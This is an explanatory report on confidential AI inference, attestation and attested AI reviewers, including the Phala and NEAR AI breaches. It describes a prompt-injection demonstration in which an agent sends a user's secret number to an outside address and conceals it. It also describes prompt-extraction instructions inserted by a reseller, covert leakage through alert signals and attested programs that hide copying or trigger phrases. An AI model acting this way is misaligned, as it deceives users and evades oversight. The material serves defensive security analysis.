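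Encrypting the link to the GPU takes time. OLLM (2025), a company that resells access to other firms' confidential models, put the usual slowdown on Phala's system at 0.5 to 5 per cent, but its press release describes no test. A small slowdown is plausible for large models, because they spend much longer computing than exchanging data. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes as a list of numbers. If we assume, for illustration, that the encrypted link carries 4 gigabytes a second, the prompt would cross it in 10 microseconds, while the model might need several seconds to answer. Loading 284 gigabytes of weights would take 71 seconds, but this happens only when the server starts. Small models slow down more, because they finish each step quickly and so spend a larger share of their time exchanging data with the main processor.

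### Who does the checking

On its *Private Inference* page, Phala tells programmers that they can keep their existing code and change only the web address it connects to. If they need proof later, they can save a receipt number from the response. This is convenient, but the prompt has already been sent by the time anyone checks the evidence, which is too late to protect it. Elsewhere Phala advises customers to use a verified client, which checks the attestation, the connection and the receipt. A customer who changes only the web address gets a receipt without those checks.

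Phala also runs a gateway that forwards requests to other companies' confidential clouds, including NEAR AI, Tinfoil and Privatemode. Whichever cloud runs the model, the customer receives an attestation of the gateway, a signed receipt, and a reference to the gateway's attested session with that cloud. This resembles Apple's transitive trust, since the customer relies on the gateway to check the machine behind it.

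| Service | Evidence that it offers | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI | Attestations, with public code, dependencies and deployment settings | The customer's software, or a company such as Brave on behalf of its users |
| Phala | Attestation of its gateway, a signed receipt and a reference to the session behind it | The customer, with a verified client; otherwise Phala's gateway |
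| OLLM | Attestations displayed in its own "scanner" | OLLM, unless the customer examines the attestation separately |
| Venice, a reseller | End-to-end encryption to machines that run NEAR AI's or Phala's software | The customer's software, although Venice's server handles part of each request |

The reseller's servers can undo the protection, as a researcher called KTibow showed with Venice in November 2026. A customer's app encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can read it, and sends a public key that the machine uses to encrypt the answer. In Venice's format, this reply key travels outside the encryption, in a part of the request that Venice's server always rewrites. An insider at Venice, or someone who had broken into its servers, could therefore replace the key with their own and read the answer. KTibow added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat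 everything said so far, which would reveal the prompts too.

The attestation would be valid throughout, because the protected machine would be running the approved program and following the request it received. If the app put the reply key inside the encrypted part, the reseller could not swap it. Miller reports that four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had looked at the same code and missed the flaw.

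According to Miller, the only professional audit of this software is the security firm zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, and no provider Miller knows of has a bug bounty covering its private inference. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* covers the recipes for building the protected machine's operating system, the machine's interfaces with the outside, and how dstack ties attestation to encrypted connections. In Phala's copy of the report, *dstack audit*, the reviewers say they overlooked some of the ways dstack handles keys. The audit did not cover Phala's rewrite of Intel's library for checking attestations, but the reviewers noticed that the rewrite did not check for revoked keys. Without that check, a client can keep accepting reports signed with a stolen key after Intel has revoked it. The reviewers recommended separate audits of the key handling and the library.

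Some operators pay for a wider review. The German firm Cure53 examined ExpressVPN's AI service in March 2026. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) covers the app's encryption, the servers behind it, the enclave and its attestation, key management, and the settings of the Amazon cloud account that hosts the service.

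### Rebuilding the measured program

A customer can learn what a server does from its open source code only if the code compiles to the program in the attestation. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tested how often such a match is possible. They selected 115 active projects that use a TEE from a public list of open-source SGX software and from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces. They then compiled the latest release of each project that published its source code and either a measurement or the finished program to compare the result with. When the result differed, they asked the developers why.

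| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Examined | 115 |
| Published both source code and a reference for comparison | 27 |
| Compiled | 25 |
| Matched with public instructions alone | 7 |
| Matched after the developers supplied missing information | 3 |

The researchers could not reproduce 105 of the 115 projects, or 91.3 per cent. Most failed at the first step, 59 of them because the developers had published source code but no reference, so a customer could read the code but had no way to connect it to a running server.

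Many of the mismatches had mundane causes. Microsoft's CCF, a framework for confidential applications, matched only when the researchers compiled it in a folder with the same name as Microsoft's. The instructions for Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside SGX, named one version of Linux, but the developers had built the release on another. Versions of the NGINX web server and the MongoDB database generated a new certificate during each build and included it in the measured program, so no two builds could match. Secret Network signs its SGX program with a key that it does not disclose.

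Signal's contact discovery was one of the seven projects that matched using only public instructions. Three of the 27 projects came from Edgeless Systems, which makes Privatemode. One matched from public instructions, one matched after its developers helped, and one did not match. Phala's blockchain software compiled but did not match, and its developers did not reply. These projects are separate from the companies' AI services, so the results are a guide to each company's habits, not a test of its inference cloud.

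Build tools made a clear difference among the 84 projects that did not come from universities. Of the seven that used tools such as Nix, which fix the exact version of every build input by its hash, three matched, compared with three of the 57 that specified no main build system. Wilde and colleagues calculated that differences this large between build systems would arise by chance only about 1.2 per cent of the time. The chip mattered less. Four of 14 AMD projects matched, compared with six of 65 on SGX and none of three on Intel TDX, but these differences could be due to chance.

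TDX, which many AI clouds use, adds a complication because its attestation contains five measurements, four of which can change while the machine runs. When the researchers rebuilt Secret Network's TDX image, two of the five measurements matched.

The researchers then interviewed 12 developers of SGX software, half of them academics. Only one treated reproducibility as a priority, while eight gave it little or no priority. The most common difficulty, which six mentioned, was that they did not control the whole build, since other teams ran the build servers and the packages they relied on kept changing. Four thought developers were unaware of the issue or misunderstood it, and four blamed the complexity of enclaves. Seven took "reproducible" to mean that other people could repeat the program's results, as it does in science.

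One developer said that companies know about the problem "but they don't care about this". Another, whose company does produce reproducible builds, said companies can get away with this because customers call the feature important until they learn how much work verification takes, and then settle for a ticked box instead of checking. Making a build reproducible takes the developer modest effort. In one project, it took a single employee five or six weeks.

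Another interviewee thought reproducibility was "virtually impossible" for confidential virtual machines, which contain far more software than an SGX enclave. The four AMD projects that matched are evidence against this. But the researchers didn't compile a full AI inference server, which has GPU drivers and an inference engine on top of the operating system, and the interviewee's worry is more reasonable for such a server.

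### Two break-ins at Phala

Phala's customers lost secrets twice in 2026 without anyone defeating the TEE. According to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), some commands for changing a customer's confidential virtual machine did not check that the sender owned it. Between 31 May and 1 June, an attacker used these commands to replace a script that runs before the customer's application starts, and copied secrets from the machines. Phala fixed the commands, undid the changes and emailed the customers. The 2025 audit had already reported that code running before launch could leak secrets under dstack's default key handling.

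A broad experiment on AI providers revealed the other break-in. Between July and November, researchers at Dragos, an industrial security firm, sent about two million prompts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI companies. Each prompt contained a unique web link or a fake password or key. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* explains that because each link, password or key existed only in its prompt, any use of it proved that somebody had read the prompt. Thieves used planted Amazon keys for tens of thousands of requests.

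Phala then disclosed that an attacker had compromised a server handling OpenRouter requests for DeepSeek V4 Flash. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* reports that the intrusion took place on 21 and 22 October and may have lasted until 8 November, and that the attacker also took application credentials from the affected virtual machines. OpenRouter dropped three providers. Miller and ENTER.CO both list Phala among them but disagree about the other two, and Network Security Magazine reports that OpenRouter named none of them. Phala received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter in the month up to 11 November and none after that date.

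Phala's whole business is private inference, so its customers had reason to expect a TEE. Miller found that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and that the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard. Another developer, Steve Phillips, had earlier reported that Phala was sending customers' traffic through software left in such a mode. Miller believes the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly, and he is probably right. OLLM's assurance that its gateway processes every request to a Phala model "inside a hardware-isolated enclave" therefore depended on Phala's settings at the time.

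A client that checks the attestation itself should refuse a server in the wrong mode. But these prompts came through OpenRouter, so the customers' own software normally had no direct connection to Phala through which to check.

The Dragos method complements attestation because it tests what happens to a prompt rather than which program received it. But it detects theft only if the thief uses the stolen data, so it would miss a rival developer who quietly read the other side's training records.

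### The NEAR AI breach

In November 2026 an attacker got inside a TEE at NEAR AI through the program that ran the model. The program was SGLang, a widely used open-source inference engine. The attack combined three weaknesses, which Miller reconstructed from NEAR AI's public files:

1. SGLang has administrative commands, including one for updating a model's weights. This command turns data that it receives back into running code, so SGLang's developers meant operators to protect it with a password.
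2. NEAR AI's settings never included a password. Any program that could reach SGLang could send it the command.
3. NEAR AI's own proxy stood between SGLang and the outside world. A bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through.

The attacker could then run code on one inference server, inside the protected environment. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, describes what followed. The attacker moved from the server into the company's other systems and reached one behind Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already retired. They downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users from it, along with plan and balance details for some of them. They also reached 18 AI agents on an older system that did not run in a TEE, and took their chat histories, settings and logs. Two customers' access keys were visible in logs.

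The attacker could also have read requests as the inference server processed them on 8 November, including those in confidential mode, but NEAR AI has not established that they did. It found no sign that anyone had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

The attacker is known to have taken data only from ordinary systems outside the TEE. They could also have read requests inside it, which is the more serious failure because confidential mode exists to keep those requests from everyone, including NEAR AI. The company acknowledged that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

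The attestation would not have warned anybody, because the attacker's code arrived after the machine had started.

NEAR AI revoked all sessions and administrators' credentials, replaced the agents' tokens, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix on every inference server. It also paused its cloud service during the investigation, according to The Block. NEAR AI has promised to examine the inference software and the services around the enclave as rigorously as the enclave itself.

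Miller places the intrusion between 6 and 8 November, whereas NEAR AI mentions possible exposure of requests only on the 8th. According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), NEAR AI told users who had not heard from it that they did not need to do anything, but did not say whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server. It also did not say which versions of SGLang were affected or whether the project had released a fix, which other companies running SGLang would want to know.

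It is also unclear whether the breach affected users of Brave, a web browser whose assistant, Leo, runs some chats on NEAR AI's machines with the model GLM 5.3 Flash. The settings file that Miller cites for the missing password is for a server running that model, but this does not establish which server the attacker reached, and NEAR AI has not said.

NEAR AI's openness nearly prevented the attack. teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every software image that NEAR AI had released since July and published the results. In August it reported that SGLang's administrative commands needed no password, and in September it noted that only the proxy kept outsiders away from them. It missed both steps of the attack, which were the command that could run code and the bug in the proxy, and wrote afterwards that its audits had "recorded the open door". Nobody secured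 the commands before the attack, and the same public files were available to anyone planning one.

The command that let the attacker in would worry the two AI developers even if it could not run code, because it is meant to change a model's weights on a running server. Both developers could check the hash of the agreed model when the machine started, and whoever could reach the command might then replace it with a model that always answered "no". The developers would need to remove every such command from the image before approving it. They would also have to assume that either of them might be an attacker, since each is allowed to send the go-between large amounts of data of its own choosing.

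### OpenAI's Private Inference

Leading AI companies have also begun to test confidential inference for models whose weights are secret. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced on 25 November 2026 that some customers were trying a service called Private Inference. According to a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), it uses confidential computing to protect companies' prompts and the model's answers during processing. OpenAI had shown the service at DevDay, its developer conference, and expected to release a preview in the autumn. The test is open to a small group of businesses. Shekar, who leads the project at OpenAI, described it as a first step while the company obtains more confidential computing capacity.

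Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes Private Inference as part of Private Intelligence, a range of business products that also includes Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse without letting OpenAI's staff read the content. OpenAI has published a white paper on the safety system. It has not disclosed Private Inference's technical design, participating customers, launch date or price, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*.

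Outsiders therefore don't know whose chips the service uses, whether customers' own software will check the attestation, or whether OpenAI will publish the measured programs. Unlike the models at Phala and NEAR AI, this one will not be available for customers to download and examine. At most, they could get a hash of it, as WhatsApp's users can.

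## Attested programs that judge, report or certify

OpenAI's Private Inference, like the services before it, protects text that a customer sends. The customer can judge the answer, unlike the two AI developers in the earlier example. By late 2026 a few systems were doing something closer to the go-between's job. Apple uses Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to certify photographs for strangers, and OpenAI is testing a program that reviews private text and reports misuse. A research prototype lets the user inspect a record of everything that leaves the protected machine.

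### How Apple certifies a photograph

Apple Reference Image is an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which Apple (2026) introduced in September as an answer to realistic AI-generated pictures. Other systems follow an industry standard called C2PA and attach a record of origin after the camera's software has processed the picture. Apple objects that someone who controls the phone's operating system could replace the picture before the phone signs it. Apple therefore put the first signature inside the camera sensor:

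1. The sensor signs the raw pixels, together with a hash of the time and device records, before the operating system receives them. It made its private key in the factory, and Apple certified the public half.
2. The phone's Secure Enclave signs a hash of the sensor's signature, along with settings such as the zoom.
3. When the photographer chooses to develop the picture, the phone checks a PCC server's attestation and uploads the signed raw file.
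4. PCC verifies both signatures, confirms that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone, and checks the time records.
5. A neural network scores how closely the raw data resemble the output of an iPhone sensor.
6. PCC turns the raw data into a viewable picture and checks whether Apple has revoked the photo or the sensor. Apple's signing service then signs the result.

The time records give a window, not an exact time. The phone collects a signed timestamp from Apple about every 15 minutes and requests another after each photo. If the last timestamp before a photo is 14:00 and the next is 14:08, the phone took the photo between those times. The window is much wider if the phone was offline for two days. According to Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works*, if the earlier timestamp fails verification, Apple uses 31 March 2026 as the start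 of the window because the feature did not exist before then.

Software has to work out the colours and correct for the lens to turn raw pixels into a viewable picture. If the phone did this, a hacked phone could alter the picture, so Apple moved the work to PCC. In the earlier services, attestation protected users from the operator. Here PCC also protects the public from a dishonest photographer, much as the go-between would have to protect each developer from the other.

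### What reaches the viewer

The photographer's phone checks PCC's attestation, but the viewer's device never connects to PCC. As Apple describes the system, the viewer's device relies on the signature and on a locally stored list of revoked photos. The viewer therefore trusts Apple's signing service to sign only what PCC has validated. If the service signed a fake, studying PCC's published software would not reveal it.

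Apple says it signs the pictures itself because other systems make a photographer or an institution vouch for an image, which could endanger someone working in a war zone (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Apple's Verified Photography System*). A reader of Schneier's post replied that Apple now does the vouching, after the photographer has uploaded the picture to Apple's servers. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers made a similar point about anonymity, which depends on Apple's cloud. The anonymity also starts only when PCC has developed the photo. Another of Schneier's readers quoted Apple's warning that an undeveloped file may contain the phone's serial number.

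Apple can revoke one photo or every photo from a sensor. To make this possible, it keeps a private record of which sensor took which photo, though the service that holds this record never receives the pictures. One reader asked what would stop someone from declaring a journalist's phone compromised to discredit the journalist's evidence. Whether that could happen depends on Apple's judgement and on any legal orders it receives. The two developers should not let their host withdraw a "yes" in this way. Each could keep its own signed copy of every answer.

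A valid signature also doesn't establish that the scene was real. Someone could photograph a generated image on a good screen, and the sensor would sign the result as a genuine capture. Mediafax's *Apple introduce un sistem* explains that the neural network is meant to reduce this risk. Engadget describes the network more narrowly, as a check that the data look like the output of an iPhone sensor, but an iPhone photograph of a screen would also come from such a sensor. Neither account gives an error rate. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomed the feature after arguing for one like it for more than a decade at the human rights group WITNESS, but said it left questions unanswered.

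Apple's design helps with the problem of false input because the hardware that records the evidence also signs it. If two developers typed up their own training records and sent them to the go-between, the records would have no comparable signature, and even a program that worked correctly would give a wrong answer if one developer left out a run.

### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, announced in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), has to judge what people intend, and no sensor can provide a signed reading of that. Some business customers use OpenAI's models on the condition that the company keeps none of their text, and its existing safety checks for these customers look at one interaction at a time. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example of what these checks can miss,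 a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest that somebody is preparing a cyber attack. Anthropic dealt with the same problem by requiring business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days' data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Under OpenAI's scheme, the earlier text stays on machines that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on its own machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. An automated reviewer reads related interactions together. If it finds signs of misuse, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI's staff can't read the text even then, but OpenAI does keep images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, because American law requires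 it to report such material.

It is unclear whether a customer can check the reviewing program. OpenAI promises in its announcement that its staff have no copy of the customer's keys, but does not mention attestation. The reviewer has to read the customer's text to judge it, so the customer needs to know what else the program does with that text. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, says confidential computing and remote attestation could support safety checks without routine human access. Tetali also calls this an open area and lists software updates and appeals among its difficulties. The talk suggests where OpenAI is heading, but it does not establish that Private Safety Processing lets customers verify the reviewer today.

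OpenAI published a white paper on the system on 22 September. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the system as allowing each review to release only predefined signals of limited size. The summary does not mention attestation either, and it treats the total amount of information that many reviews could disclose as an open problem.

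Small signals do add up. Suppose there are ten categories of alert and four levels of severity (both numbers are invented). Counting "no alert", the reviewer can send 41 different signals:

information per review = log2 41 ≈ 5.4 bits
random 12-character password = 12 × log2 94 ≈ 79 bits
reviews needed to spell out the password = 79 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 15

A dishonest reviewer could encode a password in its alerts despite the limit on each signal. A go-between that answers "yes" or "no" a few times a year could leak very little this way, because each answer reveals at most one bit.

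Mistakes are harder to handle. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about false alarms. OpenAI says that customers who appeal can choose to share relevant information, so a customer wrongly accused by the reviewer may have to give up some of the privacy that the system protects. After a false "yes" from the go-between, an innocent developer would similarly have to choose between opening its training records to its rival and living with the accusation.

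### Recording a disclosure before making it

Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany built CORDE, a system that keeps anything derived from a user's data inside the protected machine unless the service first records exactly what it will send, to whom and why. This rule covers reports to the provider, including safety reports, and requests that an AI agent sends to outside websites.

The model runs in one TEE and the record, called the ledger, in another. A session works as follows:

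1. The user's software checks the attestation of the machine that runs the model, and asks it which ledger it uses. The ledger's public key serves as its name.
2. The user sends a request.
3. Before the agent sends anything out, the program around it submits the contents, recipient and reason to the ledger.
4. The ledger stores the record on several machines and confirms that it has done so. If no confirmation arrives, nothing leaves.
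5. The program sends the data to the recipient.
6. Later, the user asks the ledger for their records and includes a random number. The ledger signs that number together with the count of the user's records, so the user can check that none is missing.

The first step prevents the provider from writing to one ledger and showing the user another. Both ledgers could pass attestation, since both would run the right software, but they would have different keys.

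In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number, told it not to send the number to anyone outside, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address and not to mention it. The agent followed the hidden instruction, and its reply to the user contained only the opening hours. However, the ledger held the full outgoing request, including the number.

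The user then sent the provider a description of the problem that left out the secret. A second agent read the saved conversation inside the protected machine and wrote a report identifying the web page as the source of the instruction. The ledger recorded the report before the provider received it. The report left out the secret because the model followed its instructions. No filter enforced this, but if the model had included the secret, the user would have had a record of it.

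To measure how much the ledger slows an agent, Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The tasks took an average of 153.66 seconds without the ledger and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44 per cent. The agent made about 18.5 outside requests per task, and recording each one took 43 milliseconds. All 13,402 requests that arrived at the imitation services matched a record in the ledger. When the researchers deliberately made the ledger fail, the requests did not go out. The agent completed only 96 of the tasks, both with and without the ledger, so the test is good evidence about speed and record-keeping but not about how a capable agent would behave.

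CORDE reveals a leak only after the recipient has the data. It assumes that the provider cares about its reputation and will not, for example, record a message in a code that only it can read. A company with millions of customers has reason to behave that way, but a rival developer might accept being caught if the gain were large enough. The openness also makes misuse harder to police, because a user planning an attack could read the report and see what had given them away.

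The mechanism would suit the go-between's answers better than its inputs. Both developers could see from the ledger that the program had sent them the same "yes" or "no" and had sent nothing else to anyone.

### Two approved programs, one of which keeps the picture

Apple's certificates and CORDE's records both depend on an attested program doing what people expect. Haldar, Chandra and Franz argued in 2004 that attestation can't guarantee this, in a passage that Husain and Nguyen quote: "Cryptography is good at certifying entities — it is not suitable for certifying behavior."

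Husain and Nguyen applied the objection to Apple Reference Image, since PCC has to read a photo's raw pixels to develop it. In the experiment with 27 photographs described earlier, two approved programs returned identical pictures, and one kept enough data to rebuild a small version of each. The size of the kept data explains why the rebuilding worked so well:

64 × 64 pixels × 3 colours × 4 bytes = 49,152 bytes, or 48 KB

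The gradient was therefore as large as an uncompressed copy of the small picture.

The experiment ran in three Docker containers on an ordinary computer and used none of Apple's servers or software. A software key stood in for the chip's signing key. Husain and Nguyen built the log themselves and entered both programs in it. When they removed the second program from the log, the client refused to connect. The experiment therefore assumes the dishonest program has been approved. It does not show that Apple would approve such a program or that outside researchers would overlook it. Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple trains on these photographs.

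The acceptance rule alone implies that the client would accept both programs. In tests that estimated the delay from copying, the second program's typical response was at most 2.1 milliseconds slower, and in some runs there was no difference. A copy of 512 by 512 pixels would take up about 3 MB, which is easy to store, but a full copy of the largest test photo would take up about 1.5 GB, which would be harder to hide. The exact rebuilding worked only because the program calculated the gradient from one photo at a time and used a simple type of network.

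Such copies would be useful to Apple because raw pixels with a verified origin are valuable for training camera software and detectors of fake images. Husain and Nguyen report that Apple's privacy notice lets some records, such as photo identifiers, remain after a user turns the feature off. The notice does not say that Apple keeps the pixels.

A dishonest verdict could go undetected in the same way. Suppose the go-between's program answered "no" whenever a certain phrase appeared in the records. It would match an honest program on every test that did not include the phrase, and its attestation would still be valid.

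### Reading the code

*Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's reply that experts "can examine the software that does the work". This is a strong reply to the experiment as it stands, because in PCC the second program's image would be public. A researcher who found it calculating gradients when it was supposed to be developing photographs could embarrass the company by reporting it.

The reply holds only if someone looks and the search is feasible. Dittmar and colleagues identify the missing function names and the lack of reproducible builds as obstacles. The path traversal fault in PCC was an accident that nobody had tried to hide, yet it may have been there for 19 months before Apple fixed it. Husain and Nguyen add that reviewers would have to examine a program's settings, data files and model weights as well as its code.

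Developing a photograph is well suited to inspection because the steps are fixed arithmetic. If Apple made the developing program open and deterministic, as one of Husain and Nguyen's alternatives would require, a photographer could run it independently and compare the result with Apple's, byte for byte. This would check the picture but not whether the neural network's score is right, since rerunning the network would only confirm that it gives the same score.

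### Limits on what a program can keep or send

Reviewers have less to search for if the program has nowhere to keep a copy. Husain and Nguyen recommend that the program for developing photographs have only temporary memory, with no lasting storage or outside connections unless independent auditors have approved them. Under these limits, the program could calculate a gradient but would lose it when the memory was cleared. Husain and Nguyen also recommend that Apple list exactly which derived data leave PCC.

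CORDE applies several of these limits. The containers that run the model have read-only disks and keep temporary files in memory. A checking tool examines the agent's code before use and rejects any part that writes private data elsewhere without declaring it. Only 184 lines of CORDE's own agent code needed this check, but they call other libraries, so the tool had to follow 41,622 basic operations. This took under eight minutes. The check does not cover the inference engine, the login system or the code that talks to the ledger, so users have to trust those parts or review them by hand.

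These limits control how much information gets out, but they don't prevent wrong answers, because a false "no" is the same length as a true one.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can establish that a program has a property for every possible input, whereas a reviewer or a test covers only some. For example, a proof might establish that single-threaded programs built from a certain software library can't crash with a memory error. In a machine-checked proof, a small separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

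Proofs like this could remove many of the ordinary bugs that let attackers into enclaves, but each proof covers only the cases in its statement. One flaw V12 found in Signal's contact discovery was a memory error that occurred only when two workers ran on the same part of the database. A proof about single-threaded programs would not have ruled it out.

The property Husain and Nguyen ask for is harder to prove, but it can be stated. For example, a proof could show that once the developing program has replied, nothing that depends on the photograph remains in storage or has gone anywhere else. The proof would also have to cover the compiled program that the chip measures, unless the build were reproducible. If someone did this for the code around a model, the two developers could be confident that the go-between was not keeping their records.

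### Why a model's judgement escapes all of these

Inspection and proof both need a statement of what the program should do. One can write down the arithmetic for developing a photograph, but nobody has a formula for deciding whether thousands of pages of training records reveal a forbidden run. If the developers had one, they could run an ordinary program instead of a model.

Attestation can still establish which model answered. CORDE's loader, for example, compares the model's files with hashes in the measured software before it lets the model start. Husain and Nguyen also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a computer followed an approved procedure without revealing the input, though this takes a great deal of computation for neural networks. Either method would show that the agreed weights produced the answer, but not that the answer was correct. In the café demonstration,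 a fully attested machine ran the intended model, and the model still followed the instructions on the web page.

Reviewers can't practically check a model by reading its weights, as they would check a program by reading its code. The weights are billions of numbers, and no line among them shows where the model decides a run is too large. People therefore test models on examples. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen cases correctly, its error rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That figure holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test, and a developer with something to hide would choose its own records. If the model's weights are public, the developer could also try different wordings on its own copy until one produced a "no".

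## Proposals for attested AI between rival states or developers

Most published proposals for AI intermediaries are still designs on paper. One of the simplest comes from business. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) considers an inventor who wants to sell an idea. An investor won't pay without seeing the idea, but an investor who has seen it can use it without paying. The inventor therefore shows nothing:

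inventor's payoff = α₀ × ω
investor's payoff = 0

Here ω is the value of the idea and α₀ is the share the inventor can get without a deal. If the idea is worth $10 million and α₀ is 0.3, the inventor gets $3 million and nobody gets the other $7 million. The paper's remedy is to let AI agents for the two sides negotiate inside a TEE. The machine erases the conversation if the talks fail, so the investor's agent can study the idea without the investor learning it.

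An agent in that position can learn about the machine it runs on only from its text input. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tested ten models in such negotiations. The models reacted to a failed attestation but could not reliably confirm a valid one. The two AI developers in the earlier example could avoid this weakness, because their own software would check the attestation before sending any records.

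Shumailov and colleagues describe an audit that is closer to the developers' case. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data safely, and the company wants to keep its business secrets. The two agree on a model and a prompt, and the model reads the company's code and can output only "YES" or "NO". Shumailov and colleagues say there is no standard for who should run the system, and suggest a neutral host that all parties trust.

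Shumailov and colleagues also tested how well a model could replace a cryptographic protocol. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 networks of points and asked whether a proposed colouring gave connected points different colours. The model was right 35 per cent of the time. When it approved a colouring it was usually correct, but it recognised only 14 per cent of the valid ones. Models have improved greatly since, so these figures are a poor guide to what a go-between could do now. A more useful finding is that the model wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than it judged one correctly itself. This suggests using a model to read the untidy documents and an ordinary program to do the calculations.

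### A working prototype

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system for auditing a model when the auditor and the model's owner don't trust each other. The owner sends encrypted weights to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall score, with an attestation that ties the score to hashes of the model and the test. A public log records the result, and users can later check that their answers come from the audited model.

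The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, because Amazon's enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU). This made it very slow:

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

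At these rates, processing ten million tokens of training records in the enclave would cost $580 and take about 63 days, compared with 14 hours on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a system with confidential GPUs to have much less overhead. The scores were lower because the researchers compressed the model to fit it into memory, which made the audited copy slightly worse than the original.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that TEEs suit limited checks on a single GPU better than proving what happened in a whole training run. The go-between's task is easier because it only reads records of the run. But a large model would still need several GPUs, and Meta's service sends data between GPUs unencrypted.

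### Designs for states

Proposals for states have to allow for a stronger attacker. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that rival states jointly build, inspect and monitor a data centre in a neutral country. A state that had to prove its compliance would send encrypted data there, the other state would send its tests, and both would learn only the result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of examiner for such data. Fixed programs need their programmers to foresee every case. Human auditors can adapt, but nobody can wipe their memory afterwards. AI agents can adapt and have their memory wiped, although it was unclear in 2025 when they would be reliable enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes an AI reviewer that reads a developer's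 code and notes and reports only signs of banned research.

These authors rarely use the attested services as evidence that their plans would work. Shumailov and colleagues cite none of them. Schnabl and colleagues compare their system to Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) and write that anyone can rebuild and inspect the environment. This overstates Apple's openness, because outsiders can inspect its software images but can't rebuild them from source. Harack and colleagues instead use the secure rooms where Microsoft and Huawei let governments read their source code as an example of controlled access to secrets. Scher cites commercial tools that review code for bugs. Baker and colleagues treat the record of secure hardware largely as a warning, citing the many attacks on SGX and failures in the start-up protection of devices from Apple, NVIDIA and others.

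### One limit and two sets of records

Suppose the two developers have agreed that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that a go-between will check their records every three months. The sum for one run is simple:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and work at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days, the run uses about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the limit. If the records contain four such runs, each starting from the model the previous one produced, every run is within the limit but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeds it. Whether they count as one run depends on what the engineers were doing, which the model checking the records has to work out from code, logs and notes.

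Both developers have to accept the model. If its weights are public, both can test it, but either can also search for wording that fools it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of a verification method and keeping others secret. Each developer could therefore add a private test. The side being tested then needs to know that the hidden test isn't checking for something else, which Harack and colleagues call the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. They suggest checking hidden tests against open ones that both sides trust, but present this as a research idea.

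Private tests also make false accusations easier. If the go-between answered "no" only when both developers' tests found nothing, either developer could force a "yes" with a test that always raised an alarm. A disagreement between the tests should therefore lead to further examination rather than a verdict.

The software is easier to agree on, especially if it's small. Each developer can read the source, compile it on its own computers and sign the measurement only if it matches the other's. This requires a reproducible build, which Wilde and colleagues found to be rare.

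The developers also have to choose where to put the machine. In the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe, nothing would normally enter or leave without both sides' agreement. Either side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers if it feared an attack on the building. The host country could still seize the site. Harack and colleagues say the main technical barriers to building such a data centre are security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

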